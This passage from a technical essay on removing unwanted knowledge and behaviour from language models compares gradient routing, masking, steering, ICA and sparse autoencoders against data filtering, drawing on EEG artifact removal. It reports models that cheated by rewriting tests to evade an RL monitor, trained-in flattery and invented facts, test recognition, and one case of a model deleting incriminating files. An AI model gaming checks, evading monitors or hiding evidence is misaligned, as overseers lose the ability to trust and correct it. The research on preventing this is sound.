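$$\Delta\theta_k = -\eta\, m_k(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A mask value $m_k(z)$ of 1 lets the text update the parameter, and 0 prevents it. The text still runs through the whole network, so every parameter contributes to the prediction, but only the chosen ones learn from it.

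To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the network from scratch. On selected words in texts about the topic, block or weaken the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new ones do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The obvious alternative to routing is data filtering, which leaves texts about the topic out of the training data. With perfect labels, filtering is hard to beat because the model never sees those texts. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) puts the increase in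 loss on forest stories at about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering when half of them were labelled.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The new neurons learn from the labelled stories to predict words about forests. When the model trains on an unlabelled forest story, those neurons already predict much of it, so the loss is lower and the other parameters have less to learn. In another experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

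However, the deletion also damaged abilities the model was meant to keep. In the story experiment, the model got worse at ordinary stories as more data was routed. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief training on web text repaired most of this damage. After further training on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Training on two papers is a weak attempt at relearning, so this is modest evidence that the knowledge was gone.

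### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, think that the position of the mask caused some of the damage. The original method masks the gradient as it passes back through a layer's activations, which also distorts the gradient for earlier layers. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates the full gradient first and then sets it to zero for the parameters that should not learn, as in the formula above. It also trains the network to work without the part that will be deleted:

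| Training text | Parameters in use | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |

Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates missing labels by training a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, so 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the part that was kept. They call this leakage, although it is the reverse of leakage in EEG because it refers to unwanted knowledge in the kept part. For filtering, the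 figure is 100% by definition. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, the method's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

A commenter on Nardo's post doubted that the knowledge would stay in the removable part, because gradients flowing back through that part could cause earlier layers to learn the same material. Selective masking prevents this for labelled text by updating only the removable parameters. Earlier layers can still learn the material from unlabelled text, but the Spanish result suggests that they learn little from it in small models.

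The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and the labels came from Wikipedia's imperfect classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared masking to two filters, a weak one that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each final loss into the percentage of computing power that an ordinary model could do without and still match that loss. A high percentage means the model has learned little about the subject.

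| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the training time they saved went to other articles. Masking instead lost the equivalent of 5% of the training computation (the paper also gives 6%). It removed the most biology knowledge, and it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But on these figures, a developer content to remove 95% of biology knowledge would choose the weak filter, which barely reduced knowledge of medicine. Shilov and colleagues argue that large models learn from very few examples, so the articles a filter misses would matter more in practice, but they did not test this on a large model.

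Masking also made biology slow to relearn. When the team retrained the models on biology, the masked model needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a strictly filtered model. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, the fine-tuning method from the gating comparison, needed only 13 million. The masked model relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse overall. It had no lasting advantage over a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge.

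### Larger models and several removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Filtering the training data would require training a separate model for each version.

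With complete labels, an 800-million-parameter model with a module removed performed about as well as a filtered one. A simpler method also performed about as well. It trains the main model without the four subjects, then adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each. So when labels are complete, there is little reason to prefer routing for removing a single subject, although the modules worked together better than the adapters when several were switched on.

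The difference appeared when the team hid half of the labels. After removal, the modular model had as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model has after 60% of its training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and adapters. Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the difference but have not tested this directly. Even labelled text was only partly isolated in the modular model. It still updated the shared parameters half of the time, because stricter isolation would have made the modules less capable.

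With complete labels, the modular models stayed close to filtered ones at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more thorough as the models grew. The team trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion, the result for retained virology did not follow the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings.

Filtering has also improved. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which does less harm to other abilities. Filtering made its largest models 7,000 times slower to learn medicine, measured in compute. The paper also reports that filtering can tolerate noisy labels, where routing has shown its clearest advantage.

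### Routing cheating into a removable part

Routing can also target behaviour that a developer can only partly detect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating. Punishing the cheating a monitor detects can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return both a solution and the program that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor detected only tests that passed trivially. When the team penalised these tests, the model stopped using them but removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of attempts.

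The team then added two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete, and did not change the score. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, and all others updated both. The model learned to cheat in up to 38% of attempts, in the way the monitor could detect. Deleting the removable set brought all forms of cheating close to zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, on a version where cheating was impossible. Without routing the updates this way, the same procedure left cheating at roughly 22%.

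No undetected kinds of cheating emerged here. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already gets the maximum score with one trick gains little by finding another. In six simpler environments, some models did use undetected tricks during training, and deletion still reduced the use of those tricks.

In the largest test, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, routing showed no clear benefit, and the same setup without routing produced more correct solutions. The team trained only one model per method.

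### Fine-tuning with a direction projected out

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended. For example, a model trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Two methods use directions in activation space to prevent this. They don't require labels on individual training examples, but someone must first identify the unwanted direction.

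Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works. A researcher fine-tunes the model once and finds the main directions in which its activations have changed. A person or another model reads the texts on which each direction is most active and selects those that stand for the unwanted concept. The researcher then repeats the fine-tuning with these directions projected out at certain layers:

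$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. With a single column, this is the projection onto a fixed direction described earlier. While the projection is in place, moving the activation along an unwanted direction has no effect on later layers, so the gradient along that direction is zero and the model has to fit the training data in some other way. The researcher removes the projection after training, so the finished model can still use those directions as it did before.

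Riché and colleagues tested the method in nine setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each setup, the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, the model learned to answer in French from French texts that gave dangerous sports advice. The team then measured how much of each trait appeared on unrelated questions. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best alternatives. But the uncertainty was large, and the team chose the directions to ablate differently from the original method.

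### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Preventative steering, from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, does the opposite by adding the unwanted direction while the model trains. The direction is a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a description of the trait in ordinary language is enough to compute the vector automatically. Like the steering vectors used against test recognition, it is a difference between two average activations, in this case one for answers that show the trait and one for answers that do not.

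A simplified calculation shows why adding a trait can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose that fitting the training data requires the activations to shift by $t\,v + s\,u$, where $v$ is the persona vector and $u$ is the direction of the wanted skill. If the researcher already adds $\alpha v$, the model only has to learn

$$(t-\alpha)\,v + s\,u.$$

When $\alpha$ equals $t$, the model learns only the skill, and removing the vector after training leaves $s\,u$. If $\alpha$ is too small, some of the trait remains. The vector may also contain some of the skill. If it is $v + 0.2u$, and $s$, $t$ and $\alpha$ are all 1, the model learns only $0.8u$. Removing the vector then loses a fifth of the skill, just as removing an eye component from EEG loses any brain signal that has leaked into it.

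In the nine setups, preventative steering was among the better existing methods. Riché and colleagues proposed replacing the vector with an inoculation adapter, a set of extra weights that they train on the unwanted trait alone, freeze during the main training and then discard. Their basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than preventative steering. A version that varied the adapter's strength from token to token kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. Ward and colleagues tried preventative steering on the arithmetic puzzle. It reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with routing.

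*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserves accuracy on the MMLU exam. Tang and colleagues checked whether it also preserves a model's refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed either flattery or invented facts, which raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with increasing steering. The table compares the strongest steering with none.

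| Model | Trait | Trait left with steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flattery | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flattery | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Flattery | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Invented facts | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Invented facts | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
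| Qwen2.5-14B | Invented facts | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as steering strength increased, and the answers stayed coherent. But much of the trait remained in most cases. The steering may have been too weak, since Tang and colleagues stopped at a strength of 3. Riché and colleagues tried 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better.

Steering against invented facts changed refusals far more than it changed the trait. The models became safer, probably because the steering prevented some of the damage that the training data otherwise did to their refusals. Steering against flattery had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests fulfilled did not change, but compliance with another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

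Steering after training looks much more effective in the same study. Subtracting the vector while the model answered brought both traits below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when Llama was steered against inventing facts, which reduced it to 40%. However, Tang and colleagues steered the original models, which had far less of the trait. They also did not measure how steering affected MMLU or refusals, so we can't tell from the study which method is better for a model that has already learned the trait.

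### Unwanted knowledge that nobody named in time

All these methods require the developer to name the unwanted knowledge or trait before the training that would teach it. Absorption helps with unlabelled examples of a known category, but not with a danger that nobody has thought of. To address this, Nardo proposes setting aside many categories and deciding later which to delete. The post lists 15, including hacking, manipulation and details of the model's own training. Fifteen removable modules would allow $2^{15}$, or 32,768, combinations from one training run. Roland and colleagues have tested up to 20 modules, but only for topics in children's stories. In those tests, the removed topics became slightly easier to recover as the number of modules grew.

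Even if developers name the category in time, the removal may not be clean, because harmful and useful abilities can depend on the same knowledge, as they do in biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another and argue only that routing could reduce the harm. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the abilities overlap heavily.

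Useful learning can also end up in the removable part. In Ward and colleagues' method, honest attempts update both sets of neurons, so the model may store some of the skill in the set they later delete. They counter this by also training the model with the removable set switched off. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six simpler environments and below that of the untrained model in a third.

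## Whether the unwanted part can be separated from the rest

A developer who did not plan a removal before training has to find the unwanted part in the trained network, much as an EEG researcher has to find the eye's signals in a finished recording. Independent component analysis (ICA) can find these signals because blinks nearly meet the conditions it requires. A network's features meet some of these conditions but badly violate others.

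### The conditions for recovering the true sources

ICA recovers the true sources under four conditions. The sources must add up linearly with fixed weights, their strengths must be statistically independent, and at most one source may have a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). There must also be no more sources than channels, as the formal model in *PWC-ICA* requires.

The Gaussian condition is the least obvious. It is needed because, as *Performance Analysis of ICA in Sensor Array* explains, a sum of Gaussian sources looks just like a single Gaussian source. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent Gaussian sources with variance 1, the mixtures $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so they cannot be told apart from the originals using the data alone.

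Rare bursts are far from Gaussian. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian signal and high for one that is mostly quiet with occasional extremes. A source that is simply on for a share $p$ of the time and off otherwise has an excess kurtosis of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6.$$

The excess kurtosis of an on-off signal is 5.1 for an eye that blinks 10% of the time and about 995 for a feature active on one token in a thousand.

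Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, tested how well the method works on real EEG, where nobody knows the true sources. They ran 22 algorithms on 13 recordings, each with 71 channels. Activity in one small patch of cortex should produce a simple pattern on the scalp, that of a single electric dipole. The best algorithm found 34 components per recording, on average, whose pattern matched a dipole to within 10% of its variance. Across 18 of the algorithms, those that made the components more independent also found more dipoles, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. None of the algorithms used the positions of the electrodes, so this is good evidence that looking for independence leads to physical sources. But about half of the components did not fit a single dipole even with the best algorithm. (Some of these may still be clean, since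 a blink needs two dipoles, one for each eye.)

| Condition | EEG | Network activations |
|---|---|---|
| Sources add linearly with fixed weights | Holds well for the eyes, but not for muscles whose scalp pattern changes | Holds in part: each layer adds its output to a running total, but some properties may not lie along fixed directions |
| Sources are independent | Holds roughly for blinks, but not for brain areas that work together | Often fails, because related topics occur in the same text |
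| At most one source is Gaussian | Holds for blinks and other rare bursts | Holds for features that are active on few tokens |
| No more sources than channels | Fails, but a blink is large enough to get its own component | Fails under superposition |

Even the entries for EEG that mostly hold have exceptions. *Methods for motion artifact reduction in online brain-computer interface experiments* notes that varying tissue density disturbs the linear mixing, and that some muscle activity regularly follows a mental response, which breaks independence. Blinks separate well because they are so large. In *The Correction of Eye Blink Artefacts in the EEG*, the blink components accounted for 99.58% of the variance within 50 milliseconds of a blink's peak, although one participant had two such components instead of one. Bailey and colleagues found that eye components also carry brain signal between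 blinks, a period the 99.58% figure does not cover.

### Independence or sparsity

ICA can sometimes separate sources that are not independent. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) studied functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. They concluded that the two most popular algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work on brain scans mainly because the active regions are sparse, meaning they fill only a small part of the image.

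They first mixed two simulated images, each with one active rectangle. When the rectangles filled 4% and 5% of the image, both algorithms separated them however much they overlapped. With rectangles of 15% and 20%, both algorithms failed on a pair of independent images. Both succeeded after the researchers moved one rectangle away from the other, although this made the images dependent.

Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges of a disc, each covering 120°, or a third of the disc. In one condition the wedges overlapped by 40°, a third of a wedge, which makes them statistically independent. Independence made at most a marginal difference to how well the algorithms did. They did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the data analyzed.

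Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) rejected this conclusion in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They pointed out that the medium and large rectangles gave the sources an excess kurtosis close to 0, where these algorithms should fail. By the formula above, an on-off source has an excess kurtosis of 0 when it is on about 21% of the time. A source that is on 90% of the time, which is not sparse at all, has the same excess kurtosis, 5.1, as one that is on 10% of the time.

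To test this, Calhoun and colleagues simulated independent sources with rectangles of four sizes. The table shows the separation error; values below 0.1 are good.

| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Error, Infomax | Error, a more flexible algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
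| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Infomax did best on the very large rectangles, the least sparse of the four, so it cannot depend on sparsity. This is a convincing answer to the simulations but a weaker one to the wedge experiment, which Calhoun and colleagues did not reanalyse. They do accept that ICA can separate some sources that are not strictly independent.

The dispute matters less for blinks and network features, because a signal that is rarely active is both sparse and far from Gaussian. Either explanation suggests that a method can find such a signal even if it depends somewhat on others. SAEs, which are trained to favour sparsity, rely on the same property.

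### Three features in two dimensions

Networks break the limit on the number of sources most clearly. The smallest symmetrical example has three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120° to each other:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Suppose that the first feature is unwanted. Projecting out $d_1$ sets the first coordinate to zero. The second feature becomes $(0, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and the third $(0, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. Each has lost a quarter of its squared length, which may sound tolerable, but the two now point in opposite directions. If they are active with strengths $f_2$ and $f_3$, what remains is

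$$\left(0,\; \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(f_2 - f_3)\right).$$

When both are equally active, they cancel, and later layers can't tell this case from one in which neither is active.

ICA has the same problem here. If the three features are independent and equally strong, the activations vary equally in every direction, so ICA's two components must be perpendicular. At most one of them can line up with a feature. If that feature is $d_1$, removing the component is the same as projecting out $d_1$.

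An SAE can do better because it has a threshold. Suppose its encoder reads the first feature along $d_1$. The reading before the threshold is

$$h \cdot d_1 = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(f_2 + f_3).$$

This is negative whenever the first feature is inactive and another is active, so the SAE sets it to zero and the ablation subtracts nothing. The table compares the two edits, with every active feature at strength 1.

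| Active features | Activation | After projection | After subtraction with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Second and third | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |

The threshold prevents the edit from changing the second and third features when the first is inactive. It doesn't help in the last row, where the first and second are both active. A perfect edit would leave only the second feature, (−0.5, 0.87), but the second feature lowers the reading of the first from 1 to 0.5, so the SAE subtracts only half of the first feature.

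Real networks have far more dimensions, and the damage to any one feature is usually much smaller. Projecting out one feature reduces every other feature's squared length by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two. If $m$ features of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, these fractions add up to $m/d$, counting 1 for the target itself. In the example, the sum is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac32$. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 dimensions. If it had four times as many features, the sum would be 4. The other features would account for 3 of that, so each would lose about 0.1% of its squared length on average. Features close in direction to the unwanted one would lose much more.

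### What ICA finds in language models

ICA might still find useful components in a language model despite having too few to go round. Liu and Han tested this on three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B Base, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Their method treats every layer separately and works as follows:

1. Collect a million activations from ordinary text.
2. Scale each activation to length 1, so that a few very large ones do not dominate.
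3. Subtract the average and rescale the result so that it varies equally in every direction.
4. Rotate the axes until the strengths along them are as far from Gaussian as possible.
5. Accept the result if at least 95% of the components have settled. Otherwise, try again with half as many.

Standard ICA settled on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling the activations and accepting a few unsettled components raised this to 10.

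Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model to find out whether they mean anything. Annotators could describe 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels by writing prompts that should activate each component and similar prompts that should not. The tests supported 121 labels fully and six partly. For example, one GPT-2 component responds to video-game language. It scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave for dinner.

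This is good evidence that most components respond to something recognizable, but weaker evidence that they can be separated from everything else, because a few contrasting prompts can't reveal every other use of a component. In one of Liu and Han's examples, GPT-2 read a story in which "bank" sometimes meant a financial institution and sometimes the edge of a river. At the last mention of a river bank, components for finance and investment were still among the strongest, because the story had just mentioned counters and vaults. Removing them would have changed how the model represented "bank" there, even though the word had nothing to do with money in that context.

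Liu and Han also measured how many preceding tokens a component needs before it becomes active. The least Gaussian components tended to need the fewest, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. ICA therefore picks out a specific word or phrase more easily than a property that depends on a long passage, such as whether a conversation looks like a test.

ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE feature with the most similar direction. The match was usually moderate, with a cosine of about 0.43 for a typical component in their sample. The best matches reached about 0.7, and the worst were around 0.1 or lower. In the worst-matched example from each model, the nearest SAE feature was inactive on the text that most activated the ICA component. A suspect component that one method isolates may therefore have no single equivalent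 in the other.

The removal test used classifiers trained to recognize topics such as world news from a model's activations. Liu and Han removed the components most closely linked to one topic and measured how much worse the classifier for that topic became compared with the classifiers for other topics. When they removed a small or moderate number of components, ICA was more selective than public SAEs in all three models. When they removed many, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size, because ICA has so few components that removing many of them disrupts a large part of the activation, whereas an SAE still has thousands left.

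The classifiers were applied directly to the edited activations, so the test does not show what text the model would have generated. The benchmark's reliability is also disputed. Even so, the result suggests that ICA is worth considering alongside SAEs when the unwanted part is a single broad topic.

### Whether a second run finds the same part

If the unwanted part really belongs to the network, a second run of the same method should find it again. In a similar check on EEG, Delorme and colleagues picked seven components from one person's recording, including blinks, sideways eye movements, a forehead muscle and several brain rhythms. Across the 12 algorithms that separated the data best, the scalp patterns of the closest matches mostly correlated above 0.9 with the originals.

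Results from other brain data are less reassuring. In *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, Infomax produced more consistent components across repeated runs than FastICA. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* applied a procedure that combines many ICA runs, to stabilise the outcome, to magnetic recordings of the brain. The results of four repetitions of the whole procedure still matched known brain networks to very different degrees.

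For SAEs, the paired ablations that Li ran across random starts give a more exact answer. Let $\delta$ be the change in the network's output from ablating a feature and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match in another SAE. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over 500 images. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes. Li sampled 640 features in each of three settings and compared each with its match in four other SAEs.

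| Image model and layer | Features in each SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 57% |

The passes were not due to chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. The number of features seems to matter, since only 41% of pairs passed with an SAE with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2, which Li used to develop the test.

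Two features can fail the test even if they point in the same direction. Li shows that the difference between what they add at the edited layer, relative to the first feature's own contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their activity agrees from one part of an image to the next, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. When the directions and strengths are identical but $\rho$ is 0.8, the difference is 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that agreed well in both their reading and writing directions still failed.

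A developer could therefore train a second SAE and trust only the features whose ablation has the same effect in both. This test would be strict, and Li's results come from image models, so we don't know what share of features would pass it in a language model. Failing the test also doesn't prove that the network lacks the property. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which groups of features covered the same region of activation space in different runs, even though the individual features did not recur. In such cases a developer could remove the whole region, but this would also remove whatever else it contains.

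### One very large direction that distorts many features

Some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions and on a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can place between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction.

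An SAE can rebuild that direction in many equally good ways. Let $v$ be the large direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The SAE could use one feature that points along $v$. It could also use two tilted features whose $u$ parts cancel:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Ablating the first tilted feature leaves $(v-u)/2$. This removes half of $v$ and adds a $-u$ component that the activation did not have before. The ablation damages the network, but the damage is not evidence of what the feature means.

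Delisle and Tan found this pattern in ten models. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tilted features, which they call tiles, and different runs produced different ones. In the five models with the strongest effect, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most harm had no match in another run, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 random features. Delisle and Tan also split the contributions of those 50 most damaging features into a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it. In four models, removing only the perpendicular part caused 88% to 100% of the damage, as expected from the example.

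Massive activations also make an SAE's reconstruction error look smaller than it is for the rest of the activation. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along $v$ and the SAE reconstructs $v$ almost perfectly, the error on everything else is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside $v$, where most of the meaningful features should be.

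A fairly simple remedy is to subtract the large direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this in the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalising the total strength of the active features also worked. In the example, one feature along $v$ has a strength of 1, while the two tilted ones have a combined strength of about 1.41, so the penalty favours the single feature. Adding the penalty in GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction quality.

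The remedy works for the top-ranked features but not for the whole dictionary. Across all features, the share that recurred was still between 44% and 68%. Even these figures may overstate recurrence, because Delisle and Tan count a feature as recurring if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other run. Li's results show that features with similar directions do not necessarily have similar effects.

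### Splitting and absorption

The pressure to keep few features active can also divide a property in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, a large dictionary has several narrow features in place of a smaller dictionary's single broad feature. For example, a biology feature might split into features for viruses, genes and cells. Removing only the virus feature helps a developer who is targeting viruses, but it leaves the rest of biology in place if the developer wants to remove the whole subject.

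Li cites a 2026 study by Mencattini and colleagues that found SAEs splitting one visual concept across several features. To test whether splitting explains why so many ablations fail to carry over to a second SAE, Li replaced the single matching feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. The number of pairs that passed, out of 2,560, rose only from 304 to 345 in the first setting, from 1,057 to 1,104 in the second and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Splitting therefore seems to explain few of the failures, at least in these image models.

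Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "dangerous pathogen" with direction $p$ and "anthrax" with a perpendicular direction $q$. Its activations on every text about anthrax then contain $p + q$. An SAE could represent this with two active features, one for each direction, or with a single anthrax feature that points along $p + q$, leaving the "dangerous pathogen" feature inactive on those texts. The second option gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer active features, so training favours it.

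Ablating the general feature has no effect on texts about anthrax, because the absorbed $p$ remains in the combined anthrax feature. A gate that checks only the general feature misses those texts too. The general feature still looks like a reliable detector of dangerous pathogens, because its most active examples all fit that label. Ablating the anthrax feature removes the general information about dangerous pathogens along with the information specific to anthrax.

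Projecting out $p$ avoids this problem because it uses the activation directly, regardless of which SAE feature is active. LEACE avoids it too because it works from labelled texts. But both can damage other features in superposition, so a developer has to choose between leaving some of the unwanted part and removing some of what is worth keeping.

Absorption would produce pairs of features, one from each of two SAEs, that point in similar directions but activate on different inputs. Many of Li's failed pairs fit this description, but Li did not test whether absorption was the cause.

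### Blinks and brain regions that work together

A blink is easy to separate because it is large and rare, has a fixed pattern, and can occur alongside almost any brain activity. Two brain regions that work closely together are the opposite case. If their strengths are always equal to the same $s$, the recording contains

$$a_1 s + a_2 s = (a_1 + a_2)\,s,$$

and no method can work out from the recording alone which part of the combined pattern belongs to which region. Delorme and colleagues found what looks like an example, a component that probably combines activity from neighbouring areas on the left and right sides of the brain.

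Suspect content is most like a blink when it is a specific, recognizable pattern that the model can do without. An unwanted language is a good candidate. Liu and Han found a component for Turkish in Gemma 2 2B whose label scored 10 out of 10 in the second expert's tests. A distinctive phrase should also be fairly easy to isolate, as should a habit such as adding type hints, which Hua and colleagues trained into their model.

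Deception is closer to the case of two regions, because a model may recognize a lie with the same features it would use to tell one. General skills also seem to belong here, since labelling and copying shared features in Hoang and colleagues' experiment.

How cleanly hazardous biology can be separated from the rest of a model's knowledge depends on what the developer wants to keep. It can be separated from history much as a blink can be separated from brain activity in EEG, but not as cleanly from medicine, which involves many of the same facts. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may both need to know how a virus spreads, so a better sparse autoencoder would not let the developer remove that knowledge for one and keep it for the other.

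A model's recognition that it is being tested seems to lie in between. It is present on some inputs and not others, and developers can shift it by steering along a single direction. But it often depends on a whole conversation, which makes it harder to detect with ICA than a phrase. It may also be entangled with caution, which could explain why, when Anthropic suppressed the recognition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without its usual discussion.

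## Whether removing the suspect part removes the behaviour

Subtracting an eye component from an EEG recording cannot affect the brain, but a neural network goes on computing from the edited activation. The behaviour a developer wants to remove, such as a dangerous answer, usually comes later in that computation. The developer can therefore remove a perfectly separated part and still get the same answer. The part may have had nothing to do with the answer, it may have been one of many contributors, or later layers may have compensated for its loss.

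### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Developers often locate a suspect part with a probe. A probe that scores well shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that later layers use it. Suppose a linear probe has weights $w$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the network's output, which records how fast the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. Removing a feature with activity $f$ and direction $d$ changes the two by

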